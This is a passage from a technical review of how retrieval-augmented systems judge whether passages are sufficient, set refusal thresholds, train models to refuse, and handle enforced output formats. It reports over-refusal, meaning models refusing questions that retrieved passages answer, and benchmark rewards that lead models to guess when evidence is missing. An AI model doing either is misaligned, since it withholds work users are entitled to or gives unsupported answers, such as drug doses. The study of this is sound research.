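A single score for the whole set of passages does not identify what is missing. Scoring passages one at a time doesn't help, because none may be sufficient alone. Qiu and colleagues tested two ways of combining passage scores. Taking the highest score leads a system to answer when one passage looks supportive but evidence for another step is missing. Taking the average can hide one clear contradiction among neutral passages. These methods scored 0.59 and 0.65 on the HotpotQA test. SURE-RAG, which also measures how far the passages disagree, scored 0.90, and a model that read all the passages at once scored 0.89.

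Zhang and Sun make the requirements explicit in their CERTIFY system. A language model splits the question into single facts before it has seen any passages. To tell which of two films came out first, for example, the system needs both release dates. CERTIFY searches for each fact separately and records which passages contain it. It then applies rules of the form "if *a* and *b* are known, so is *c*" and adds each new conclusion to the known facts until nothing more follows. If the resulting set, called a Horn closure, contains the final answer, the evidence is sufficient. Otherwise, the system refuses and lists the facts it could not find.

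In the orlavin case, the answer would require a dose for a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min and a duration of treatment. ORL-12 gives the duration, but without ORL-15 the dose is still missing, no matter how many other passages discuss the drug and the kidneys.

The logic is exact, but the steps before it can fail. Most false approvals came from passages about a similarly named person or film. CERTIFY therefore requires the passage's title to name the subject of the fact, or a model to confirm the match. This requirement reduced the share of unanswerable questions that CERTIFY answered from 20.6% to 8.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions also combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and from 13.2% to 7.6% on MuSiQue.

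CERTIFY and a yes-or-no label from Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally accurate on the same answers. CERTIFY's advantage is that it also returns a derivation. The model answered 80.0% of questions correctly when given only the passages and facts in that derivation, compared with 56.7% when it read everything the search had found. CERTIFY made 17 to 22 model calls per answerable question, whereas Search-R1, a search agent in the same comparison, made about four.

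### What the errors cost in use

A check with a low error rate can still produce many unnecessary refusals if most questions are answerable. Let *p* be the share of questions without sufficient evidence, and suppose the check errs at the same rate *e* in both directions. The share of its refusals that are unwarranted is

(1 − *p*)*e* ÷ [(1 − *p*)*e* + *p*(1 − *e*)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions lack sufficient evidence. A check that errs 7% of the time, like Joren and colleagues' rater, lets through 7 of them and wrongly refuses 63 of the other 900, so 40% of its refusals are unwarranted. At 22%, Luna's error rate on the harder cases, it lets through 22 and wrongly refuses 198, so 72% of its refusals are unwarranted. Everyday questions are probably easier than these test cases, so real error rates may be lower. But a pharmacist who keeps finding the dose in the guide after a refusal may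 stop taking refusals seriously.

Zhang and Sun measured the trade-off by adding a sufficiency label to Search-R1, a working system that almost always answers. The table covers answerable questions and the same questions with their evidence deleted. The shares of correct answers with a check were calculated from other rates in their paper.

| Model that judges the evidence | 2WikiMultiHopQA: answerable questions answered correctly | 2WikiMultiHopQA: unanswerable questions answered | MuSiQue: answerable questions answered correctly | MuSiQue: unanswerable questions answered |
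|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 90% | 46% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 10% | 28% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 5% | 33% | 9% |

With Gemini as the judge, the system lost about 6 correct answers per 100 answerable questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 13 on MuSiQue, but avoided 85 and 73 unsupported answers per 100 unanswerable ones. If both kinds of error are equally bad, checking the evidence is worthwhile once about 6% of questions are unanswerable on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 15% on MuSiQue. In medicine, an unsupported dose is usually worse than a refusal, so the check would be worthwhile at much lower shares. With the small Qwen model as the judge, the system avoided almost as many unsupported answers but lost about two and a half times as many correct ones on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

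RINSE had a much smaller effect when its developers placed it in front of their twelve models. On average, the models answered 51.1% of insufficient cases with RINSE, down from 63.6% without it, and 78.3% of sufficient cases, down from 86.1%. RINSE stopped about one in five unsupported answers and one in eleven supported ones. A stricter cutoff would have stopped more of both. At this setting, the models still answered more than half of the insufficient cases, so RINSE alone would be a weak safeguard for dosing questions.

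Cautious checks tend instead to reject evidence that is sufficient. In *S2G-RAG*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to judge sufficiency on HotpotQA. It wrongly approved the evidence in 6.44% of all the cases they examined and wrongly rejected it in 31.60%. Some of those rejections may have been right, because the researchers counted evidence as sufficient if the search had found the right articles, but the judge saw only sentences that another model had picked out of them.

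### Enforcing a refusal

Results from *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) suggest that it is unsafe to pass the check's result to the model and let the model decide what to write. In the experiment, the search tool returned a refusal for questions that had no answer in the collection. Two Qwen3 models and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 mostly complied, and their average refusal rate rose from 24.4% to 83.7%. But for Anthropic's newer and stronger models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the prompt worked better on those two, but they still refused only 17.3% of the time.

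In a system with a fixed schema, when the retrieved evidence fails the check, software can simply fill in "insufficient_evidence" without asking the model for a recommendation.

The system can also search again before it refuses. Li and colleagues have their judge describe each gap in fixed fields, including the entity and the missing attribute, and software turns these into the next query. For a question about where the director of *Home Alone* was born, the first search might find only his name, Chris Columbus, and the next would look for his country of birth. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a commercial version from Google. In its example, a doctor asks for a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the system looks specifically for rashes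 and adverse events. Google reports that the system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly, but this figure doesn't measure how often it stops when no document has the answer.

A description of the gap can also fill the refusal's field for what would change the answer. Zhang and Sun tested this on refusals where the deleted fact could be traced to one of several requirements. CERTIFY identified the correct requirement in 87.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% for a random choice.

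Repeated searches give a faulty check more chances to approve insufficient evidence. If the check wrongly approves 5% of insufficient sets and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false approval in four rounds is about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). Errors on similar passages will tend to coincide, so the real figure is probably lower. Li and colleagues' system also writes an answer when it reaches its limit of four searches, even if its judge has never approved the evidence. A system for vetted documents should refuse instead.

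## Setting the refusal rule: confidence thresholds and training

An answer can be wrong because the model misread sufficient passages or because the check approved passages that don't settle the question. A system therefore needs a second rule that sets how likely to be correct an answer must be before the user sees it.

### The threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it scores on average

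*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) = (*k* + 1)*p* − *k*

A refusal scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1).

With *k* = 3, the threshold is 0.75. In a set of 100 questions, suppose 60 have a 0.9 chance of being answered correctly and the other 40 have a 0.5 chance. Answering a question from the first group scores 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 on average, and answering one from the second scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1.

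| Rule | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 74 | 26 | 0 | −4 |
| Answer only the first group | 54 | 6 | 40 | 36 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Someone has to set *k* for each use by judging how much harm a wrong answer would do. The orlavin answer, whose stated confidence is 0.93, would pass at *k* = 9 (threshold 0.9) but not at *k* = 19 (threshold 0.95). Refusals also make work for the pharmacist, who then has to find the dose elsewhere. If a refusal scores −*r* instead of 0, the threshold falls to (*k* − *r*)/(*k* + 1), which is 0.70 for *k* = 3 and *r* = 0.2.

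Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers (*k* = 0), including nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. The confidence threshold is then also zero, and answering every question scores 74 points, compared with 54 for the selective rule. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because a guess can still earn points when the search finds no clear answer.

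Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold *t* in the instructions to each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, which is the same rule solved for *k*. (Their text lists a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. A developer could put such an instruction in a prompt, but the model would have to estimate whether its confidence was above the threshold. The researchers leave open whether existing models can do this and suggest checking by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds.

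### Calibration and the confidence field

The rule depends on the true probability *p*, but software can apply it only to the number in the confidence field. Suppose the model correctly outputs 0.9 for the first group in the example but 0.8 for the second, where the true probability is 0.5. All 100 answers now pass the 0.75 threshold, and the score drops from 36 back to −4.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it marks 0.8 are correct. A common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group of answers with similar stated confidence, averaged across groups in proportion to their size. In the example, the error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, enough to cancel the whole gain from refusing.

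The confidence figures also have to separate right answers from wrong ones, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. A model that reported 0.74 for every question would be perfectly calibrated here, since 74 of its 100 answers are right, but the threshold would reject them all. Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the figures separate them no better than chance. If ties count half, the example gives 0.75, whether the model reports 0.5 or 0.8 for the second group.

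Because the inflated figures keep the answers in the same order, a developer who noticed the problem could move the cutoff to 0.85 and recover all 36 points. Developers should therefore set the cutoff using test questions with known answers, drawn from the collection the system will use, and not directly from the formula. Higher accuracy targets require more test questions. To be 95% sure that answers above a cutoff are right at least 90% of the time, a developer needs 29 such answers with no errors, and 299 if the target is 99%.

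### Stated confidence when passages mislead

Small models do badly on both measures when they answer from retrieved passages. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of general-knowledge questions, with three Wikipedia passages per question. Average calibration error ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and search method. Average AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.68, lower than in the two-group example.

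In a test to find the cause, two of the models received a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two other passages. Calibration worsened most when the added passages supported a false answer. The models' average confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone, even though the evidence now conflicted. When the added passages were merely unhelpful, average confidence rose. A longer prompt seems to make these models more certain even if the extra text is irrelevant.

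Liu and colleagues then trained the models to ignore irrelevant passages and to rely on memory when the passages conflict or don't help. Training on about 2,000 examples lowered the average calibration error from 0.41 to 0.30. Putting these rules in the prompt instead achieved about half of that reduction. An error of 0.30 is still large, and the researchers did not test bigger or commercial models, which may be better calibrated.

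The rules also don't suit a system that must answer from vetted documents, because a model that falls back on memory reports confidence in an answer that has no source. The schema's description of the confidence field should therefore specify whether the number is the probability that the retrieved passages support the answer or the probability that the answer is true. The two can differ widely when a passage contains a misprint.

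A developer can also estimate confidence by running the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree, instead of asking the model how confident it is. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. The table gives Brier scores for Llama-3.1-8B on simple English questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and always reporting 0.5 would score 0.25.

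| Passages supplied | Stated confidence | Agreement among 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.445 | 0.127 |
| Ten without the answer | 0.139 | 0.192 |
| One with the answer, nine without | 0.208 | 0.026 |

Agreement was an excellent guide when one passage contained the answer, but when none did, it was less reliable than with no passages at all. Stated confidence became more reliable with ten unhelpful passages, which doesn't fit the pattern in *NOVA*. One possible reason is that Zhou and colleagues left refusals out of this calculation, and the refused questions may have included many of the hardest ones.

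Measuring agreement requires generating 16 answers per question, and it can miss false information in the documents. For example, if every run copies the same misprinted dose, the answers agree perfectly.

### Combining confidence with a sufficiency label

Both kinds of confidence depend on the model that writes the answer. Joren and colleagues added a second signal by having a separate model label whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question. They call the combined method selective generation.

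Gemini and GPT were each asked for their two most likely answers with a probability for each, and the more likely answer was kept. The open model Gemma generated 20 answers and repeatedly judged whether its answer was correct. A smaller model, FLAMe, supplied the sufficiency label. Because FLAMe can read only short texts, the passages were split into 1,600-token chunks, and the whole set counted as sufficient if any chunk was. This shortcut can miss evidence spread over two chunks.

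They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns the confidence and the label into a probability of a false answer:

P(false) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*a* + *b* × confidence + *d* × label)))

The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* come from questions with known answers. The system refuses when the result is above a cutoff, which the developer can adjust without retraining the model that writes the answers.

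At the same coverage, adding the label raised accuracy on answered questions by 2% to 10% over confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at the strictest cutoffs, and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA at about 70% coverage. Gemma gained nothing on MuSiQue, where it got only 18.4% of all questions right and the label's fitted weight was zero. Joren and colleagues suggest that when a model is wrong this often, its confidence already predicts most of the errors that can be predicted.

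The 100-question example shows why a second signal helps. Suppose the 40 weak questions are exactly those with insufficient passages, and the model still outputs a confidence of 0.8 for them. If the system also refuses whenever the label is "insufficient", perfectly accurate labels would bring the score back to 36. Labels that are wrong 7% of the time in each direction would still give a score of about 31.

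In this version, the label alone can force a refusal, whereas in the regression a high enough confidence can outweigh it. A system restricted to vetted documents should use this version and apply the confidence threshold only to answers that pass the label check.

### Training a model to refuse

Developers can train the model itself to refuse instead of adding checks around it. Joren and colleagues tried the simplest way, replacing some answers in the training data with "I don't know". The models often gave more correct answers afterward but still gave false answers more often than they refused.

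Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They took questions with known supporting passages from HotpotQA and from QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. Five search methods of varying quality, including a random one, retrieved five passages for each question. The researchers made sure that the supporting passages were present in a random half of each method's results, and in the other half they replaced them with passages that don't answer the question. The split differed between search methods, so the same question could appear both with and without its evidence.

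The model had to do one of two things. It could quote the evidence and answer, or it could state that the evidence was insufficient and, if it wished, add an answer from memory. The reward had several stages:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | 0 |
| Valid format, wrong judgment of the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correct judgment that the evidence is insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correct judgment that the evidence is sufficient | 1.5, plus a score for the quoted evidence and the answer |

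For each prompt, the model generated eight responses, and training favored those that scored above their average. Answers from memory received no reward, so training did not encourage them.

These rewards imply their own threshold. Let *q* be the chance that the evidence is sufficient and *c* the average extra score for quoting and answering. Treating the evidence as sufficient earns 0.5 + *q*(1 + *c*), and treating it as insufficient earns 0.5 + (1 − *q*). The first is larger when *q* > 1/(2 + *c*), which is always below one half. GRACE therefore trains a model to answer even when the evidence is somewhat more likely insufficient than sufficient. For questions about doses, a developer would need to add a penalty for wrongly treating evidence as sufficient.

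In the tests, a question counted as unanswerable if an ordinary search had failed to find its supporting passages, which is more realistic than removing the passages by hand. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, graded the responses.

| Model | QASPER: answerable, correct | QASPER: unanswerable, refused | HotpotQA: answerable, correct | HotpotQA: unanswerable, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompt only | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
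| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Trust-Align | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |

On QASPER, GRACE greatly increased correct refusals while losing few correct answers. The HotpotQA results are less impressive. Qwen's refusals rose by only 5.4 points, or 11 questions, compared with using a prompt with three worked examples, and the researchers ran each experiment once. Llama's refusals fell by half, although it had previously refused or failed most of the answerable questions too. After training, the models still failed to flag between a quarter and more than half of the questions that lacked evidence.

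"Refused" here means the response included a warning about the evidence. The response might also contain an answer from the model's memory. In a system that should answer only from vetted documents, software would have to delete that answer.

Trust-Align, an earlier method, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In this comparison, it made Qwen refuse nearly every HotpotQA question. ARENA, whose reward doesn't cover missing evidence, rarely refused. Zhao and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, and other prompts might have suited the rival methods better.

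GRACE's results also depended on the details of its rewards. When the researchers gave credit only for exact matches with the reference text, the overlap between the quoted evidence and the true evidence fell from 70 to 22 on a 100-point scale. Checking only the answers would not have revealed this drop, because the model still answered 92.6% of answerable HotpotQA questions correctly.

### Rewards for the final answer alone

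Suppose the passages don't contain the answer, but a model treats them as sufficient and answers correctly from memory. A reward based only on the final answer would give this response full marks, so training would reinforce the model's wrong judgment of the evidence. Under GRACE, the same response would receive a reward of only 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues believe this explains the results of three search agents they tested. On HotpotQA, the agents correctly classified the evidence as sufficient or insufficient about 70% of the time, compared with 83.7% for Qwen trained with GRACE. The evidence is indirect, because the agents also differed from the GRACE-trained Qwen in size and training data, and the researchers counted a request for another search as a refusal. On QASPER, the agents were about as accurate as the GRACE-trained Qwen, which the explanation doesn't predict.

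*TruthRL* (2025) tests this more directly by comparing two rewards within the same training method. With a reward that only distinguished right answers from everything else, refusals quickly fell to almost zero. The second reward gave 0 for a refusal and −1 for a false answer, and the model kept refusing some questions.

The difference comes from how the method compares responses to the same question. If a group contains only refusals and false answers, the first reward scores them all the same, so training doesn't favor refusing. The second reward scores the refusals higher. If the group also contains a right answer, both rewards favor answering. When a right answer earns 1, the second reward is the scoring rule from the start of this section with *k* = 1, so it teaches a threshold of 0.5. A larger penalty should raise that threshold.

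### Does refusal training teach a model to read the evidence?

In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, which introduced RINSE, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) object that refusal training teaches a model the limits of its own knowledge. If the reward depends on whether answers are right, the model learns to answer what it knows and refuse what it doesn't, whatever the passages contain. Both habits are harmful in a system for vetted documents. The model would answer without evidence when it had memorized the fact, and refuse a question about a new drug even when a retrieved passage gave the dose.

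The supporting results come from NeoQA, where memory can't help because the news events are invented. Four methods that judge evidence from a model's generated answer, for example by its confidence, picked the sufficient set of passages 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 77.3% for RINSE. But the answers came from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and no refusal training. The result shows that a small model's answers are a poor guide to its evidence, which is a different claim from the one about training.

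Zhou and colleagues' study provides better support. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with two methods that base refusals on what the model knows. The first, R-tuning, finds the questions a model gets wrong without documents and trains it to answer them with "I don't know". The second does much the same but includes unhelpful passages in the training prompts. The shares of correct answers in the table were calculated from the study's precision and refusal rates.

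| Training | Refused, ten passages without the answer | Refused, one of ten has the answer | Answered correctly, one of ten has the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0% | 86% |
| R-tuning | 72% | 7% | 79% |
| With unhelpful passages | 42% | 23% | 64% |

Both methods made the model refuse questions that a passage in the prompt answered. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the trained models tended to refuse questions they couldn't answer without retrieval and to ignore the helpful passage. Adding training examples with helpful passages removed these refusals but also most of the warranted ones. The model then refused only 6% of questions when none of the ten passages contained the answer.

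GRACE avoids much of this objection. Its reward depends on whether the passages contain the evidence, and the same question can appear in training both with and without that evidence, so a memorized answer isn't enough to determine which response will earn the reward. Testing GRACE on NeoQA would show how well this works when memory is useless, but neither paper does so.

Chen and colleagues' practical objections also apply to GRACE. Developers must repeat the training for every new model, and later training for other purposes can weaken its effect. They also can't use it on a commercial model they can reach only through an API, because the provider controls the training objective. A separate check works with any model and can stop a question before the developer pays for an answer.

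### Over-refusal

Researchers use "over-refusal" to mean two things. Zhou and colleagues count a refusal as excessive if the model could have answered the question from memory. By that standard, R-tuning did badly when given ten unhelpful passages, refusing 68% of such questions. In a system for vetted documents, those refusals are correct because no passage supports an answer. The second meaning, which is the harmful kind, is refusing when the passages contain the answer, as in the third column of the table above.

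Training a model to refuse better doesn't necessarily make its confidence scores more reliable. In a test with ten unhelpful passages, R-tuning improved the model's refusals but worsened its Brier score from 0.325 to 0.408. The best calibrated versions in that test almost never refused. A developer who trains a model to refuse therefore has to measure its calibration again and choose a new cutoff.

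Prompting involves a similar trade-off. In Chen and colleagues' test of twelve prompted models, Qwen3-14B answered 40.7% of the questions without sufficient evidence and refused 27.0% of those with it. The larger Qwen3-32B answered more of the questions without sufficient evidence (48.7%) but refused fewer of those with it (11.7%). The better model depends on *k* and on how often the evidence is missing.

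### Refusals in business use

Under more realistic conditions, models refuse far too little. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, built a test from Chinese business users' questions in six areas, including medicine, law and finance. In 227 cases, the documents were on the right subject but didn't contain enough to answer. Thirteen models took the test, and these are some of their scores:

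| Model | Correct refusals |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 18.1 points higher than the version of the same model that answers directly.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, though Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rarely refused in the search experiment described earlier. The researchers constructed 215 of the 227 cases because real gaps were rare in the logs. The score covers only cases where refusing was right, so a model that refused everything would get 100%.

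Only some of the requests included explicit rules for handling missing or conflicting evidence. All 13 models recognized conflicts better when requests included the rules, but only two correctly refused significantly more often. Miao and colleagues suggest that recognizing a gap is harder because it requires judging what is absent, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. The two groups contained different requests, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules.

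A model also has to follow an instruction to refuse alongside many others. The requests contained an average of 8.4 requirements, such as a role to adopt, a format or a word limit. In the part of the test with irrelevant documents mixed in, the best model met 83.8% of the individual requirements but satisfied all of them in only 26.8% of its responses. A model can easily miss a refusal rule given only as one line in a long prompt, whereas software that compares a confidence figure with a cutoff applies the rule every time.

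## What an enforced format does to accuracy

A refusal rule has no effect if the output schema leaves the model no way to refuse. Constrained decoding guarantees the form of an answer by blocking some tokens, which makes others more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this lowers accuracy.

### How blocking changes the probabilities

At each step, after setting the probability of forbidden tokens to zero, the software rescales the rest so that they again add up to one. If *P*(*s*) is the model's own probability for token *s* and *V* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

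*P*′(*s*) = *P*(*s*) ÷ *Z* if *s* is in *V*, and 0 otherwise

where *Z* is the total probability of the tokens in *V*.

Suppose a model writing a one-token answer gives probability 0.5 to the right answer, 0.2 to a wrong answer that fits the schema, and 0.3 to text that doesn't fit. The answers that fit have total probability *Z* = 0.7, so enforcement raises the probability of the right answer to 0.5 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.71 and that of the wrong one to 0.2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.29.

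| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong but valid | Malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without enforcement | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| With enforcement | 71 | 29 | 0 |

Enforcement turns about 21 of the 30 malformed outputs into right answers and about nine into wrong but valid outputs. A program would have detected all 30 malformed outputs, but it can't detect the nine wrong but valid ones.

The effect is worse when the schema excludes the right answer. In the orlavin example without ORL-15, suppose the model gives 0.9 to "no evidence", 0.06 to 500 mg and 0.04 to 250 mg. If the schema permits only doses, *Z* is 0.1, and the probabilities of 500 mg and 250 mg rise to 60% and 40%. The output is a dose, with no sign that the model would almost always have declined to give one. The PhantomFill experiment measured how often models fill such fields with invented content. A developer who runs an open model can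 record *Z*, and a value as low as 0.1 suggests that the schema excludes most of what the model would have written.

Longer answers add another distortion. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) points out that the software blocks a token only when it would break the format immediately, without considering what is likely to follow. Suppose the right dose is 250 mg, and a model starts its answer with "250" 20% of the time and "500" 80% of the time. After "250", it always finishes in the required format. After "500", it adds a warning that the schema forbids 75% of the time. The two doses are therefore equally common among the answers that fit the schema without enforcement, but with enforcement the model still gives "500" 80% of the time.

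Without enforcement, 20% of outputs are a valid answer of 250 mg, which is the right dose, and 20% are a valid answer of 500 mg. The other 60% are malformed because they add a warning after "500". A developer who discarded the malformed outputs and retried until one was valid would get the right dose half the time. Enforcement blocks the warning only after the model has written "500", so the malformed outputs become valid answers of 500 mg and the model gives the wrong dose 80% of the time.

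### Evidence of lower accuracy

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models and found that stricter formats generally lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. On school mathematics, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON and 49.3% when it also specified the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before doing any reasoning.

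Formats did less harm in classification and sometimes helped. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose among 49 diagnoses much more accurately in JSON mode, perhaps because the format restricted it to the listed options. Tam and colleagues also tested OpenAI's enforced schemas, then new, on GPT-4o-mini. The model's accuracy fell by about three points on mathematics and one on tracking shuffled objects, but rose by three on joining the last letters of words.

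Very small models can lose much of their accuracy when an output format is enforced. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. The prompt either asked for JSON or came with an enforced schema with a single answer field.

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs | 61.5% | 100.0% |
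| Right answers, including those in malformed outputs | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answers that software could use | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong but valid outputs | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The 8.7-point loss in accuracy shrinks to one point if answers in malformed outputs don't count. In arithmetic, enforcement cut right answers from 32.2% to 5.3%, but without it only 3.3% were usable. The loss is clearer in object tracking, where right answers fell from 29.0% to 16.5% even though nearly all outputs were valid without enforcement. The effect also varied by model, with Qwen2.5-1.5B losing 20 points and SmolLM2-1.7B becoming more accurate.

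Ray then had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. All the entries were valid with and without enforcement, but enforcement lowered the share of correct ones from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 incorrect entries, the only error was the length of the meeting. For example, one request was for 30 minutes with Leo, and the model entered 180, which a calendar program would have accepted.

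### A proof that enforcement cannot lower accuracy

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that under certain conditions enforcement never makes a right answer less likely. Let the right answer *Y* consist of *T* tokens. Its probability without enforcement, *P*(*Y*), is the product of the probabilities of those tokens. Enforcement divides each of them by the value of *Z* at that step, so

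*P*′(*Y*) = *P*(*Y*) ÷ (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

where the last factor belongs to the final token. Each *Z* is greater than 0 and at most 1, so *P*′(*Y*) is at least as large as *P*(*Y*). It is larger if the software blocks any token with a positive probability along the way, as in the one-token example, where 0.5 became 0.71.

The proof assumes that the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning stay the same, and that the schema permits the right answer. A schema without an escape value violates this last condition whenever the right response is a refusal. Because the proof counts an answer that software can't extract as wrong, it compares enforcement with discarding malformed outputs, not with repairing them or trying again. In the example with the forbidden warning, enforcement leaves the chance of the right dose at 20%, which is consistent with the proof, but trying again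 would have raised it to 50%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters on mathematics and last-letter problems. When the prompt and format stayed the same, enforcement matched or improved accuracy. Most of the consistent gains came from rules that limited the possible answers, such as requiring exactly four letters. On one last-letter test, Llama-3-8B scored 53.6% with or without the JSON format enforced, and 71.0% when the schema also required four letters. In a similar case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", and the four-letter rule corrected this to "oyaa".

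Strict grading explains some of the other gains from enforcement. Gemma-2-9B scored 0% on school mathematics in JSON without enforcement, because almost none of its outputs met the format, and 86.7% with it. Nguyen and colleagues counted correct JSON as a failure if the model had wrapped it in code-block markers, although many programs accept JSON wrapped this way. A developer whose software already removes these markers would gain less from enforcement.

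### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement is about how to count malformed outputs. In the one-token example, suppose a program could recover the right answer from 25 of the 30 malformed outputs. Accuracy without enforcement would then be 75%, and enforcement would lower it to 71%. Lee and colleagues recovered answers this way and found that enforcement lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points across six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The same outputs could have shown a gain under Nguyen and colleagues' marking.

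Merely asking for a format lowered accuracy more, by 3.9 points on average, probably because it changes how much the model reasons. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted outputs were shorter than the same model's free text, and that correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most. The proof doesn't cover this loss because it holds the reasoning fixed.

Nguyen and colleagues' results show how much it matters where a model reasons. In both columns of this table, the schema enforced the JSON format and the four-letter rule. The models reasoned either inside a JSON field or in free text before the JSON.

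| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.3% | 95.7% |

Neither explanation fits the calendar result, because all the outputs were valid without enforcement and the answers were short. If a model would never write a forbidden token, *Z* is 1 at every step and enforcement changes nothing, so something else must have differed between the two runs. The enforcement software may have required a particular field order or spacing, which a validity check would ignore. Ray did not isolate the cause, so the result shows that switching on enforcement can damage a working system, but not that blocking tokens was responsible.

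Commercial services may also change the prompt. Anthropic adds instructions about the expected format whenever a developer turns on its structured outputs, so comparing results with the feature on and off doesn't meet the conditions of the proof.

### Larger and newer models

Newer commercial models lose much less accuracy. Lee and colleagues found that requesting a format caused little or no average loss in Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, and that enforcing JSON did little harm. But enforcing XML cut GPT-5.4-nano's mathematics score by 59 points. The model often filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output covered only JSON.

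A demanding schema can still hurt a capable model. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) asked models for JSON with separate fields for the known values, the approach and verified steps, mostly without enforcing the schema. On hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without the format, while Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Many of Haiku's outputs reached the length limit before the answer, which may be why Lee and colleagues' simpler schema did not hurt Haiku. Even Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, or seven problems out of 133.

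Most of these tests involve mathematics or puzzles, where a model needs many steps. Answering from retrieved passages often takes fewer, so the losses may be smaller. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tests models on a task closer to this, turning customers' requests into orders. It reports that enforcing the format made no significant difference to accuracy in three of four models, and raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0% to 2%.

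### Reason first, format last

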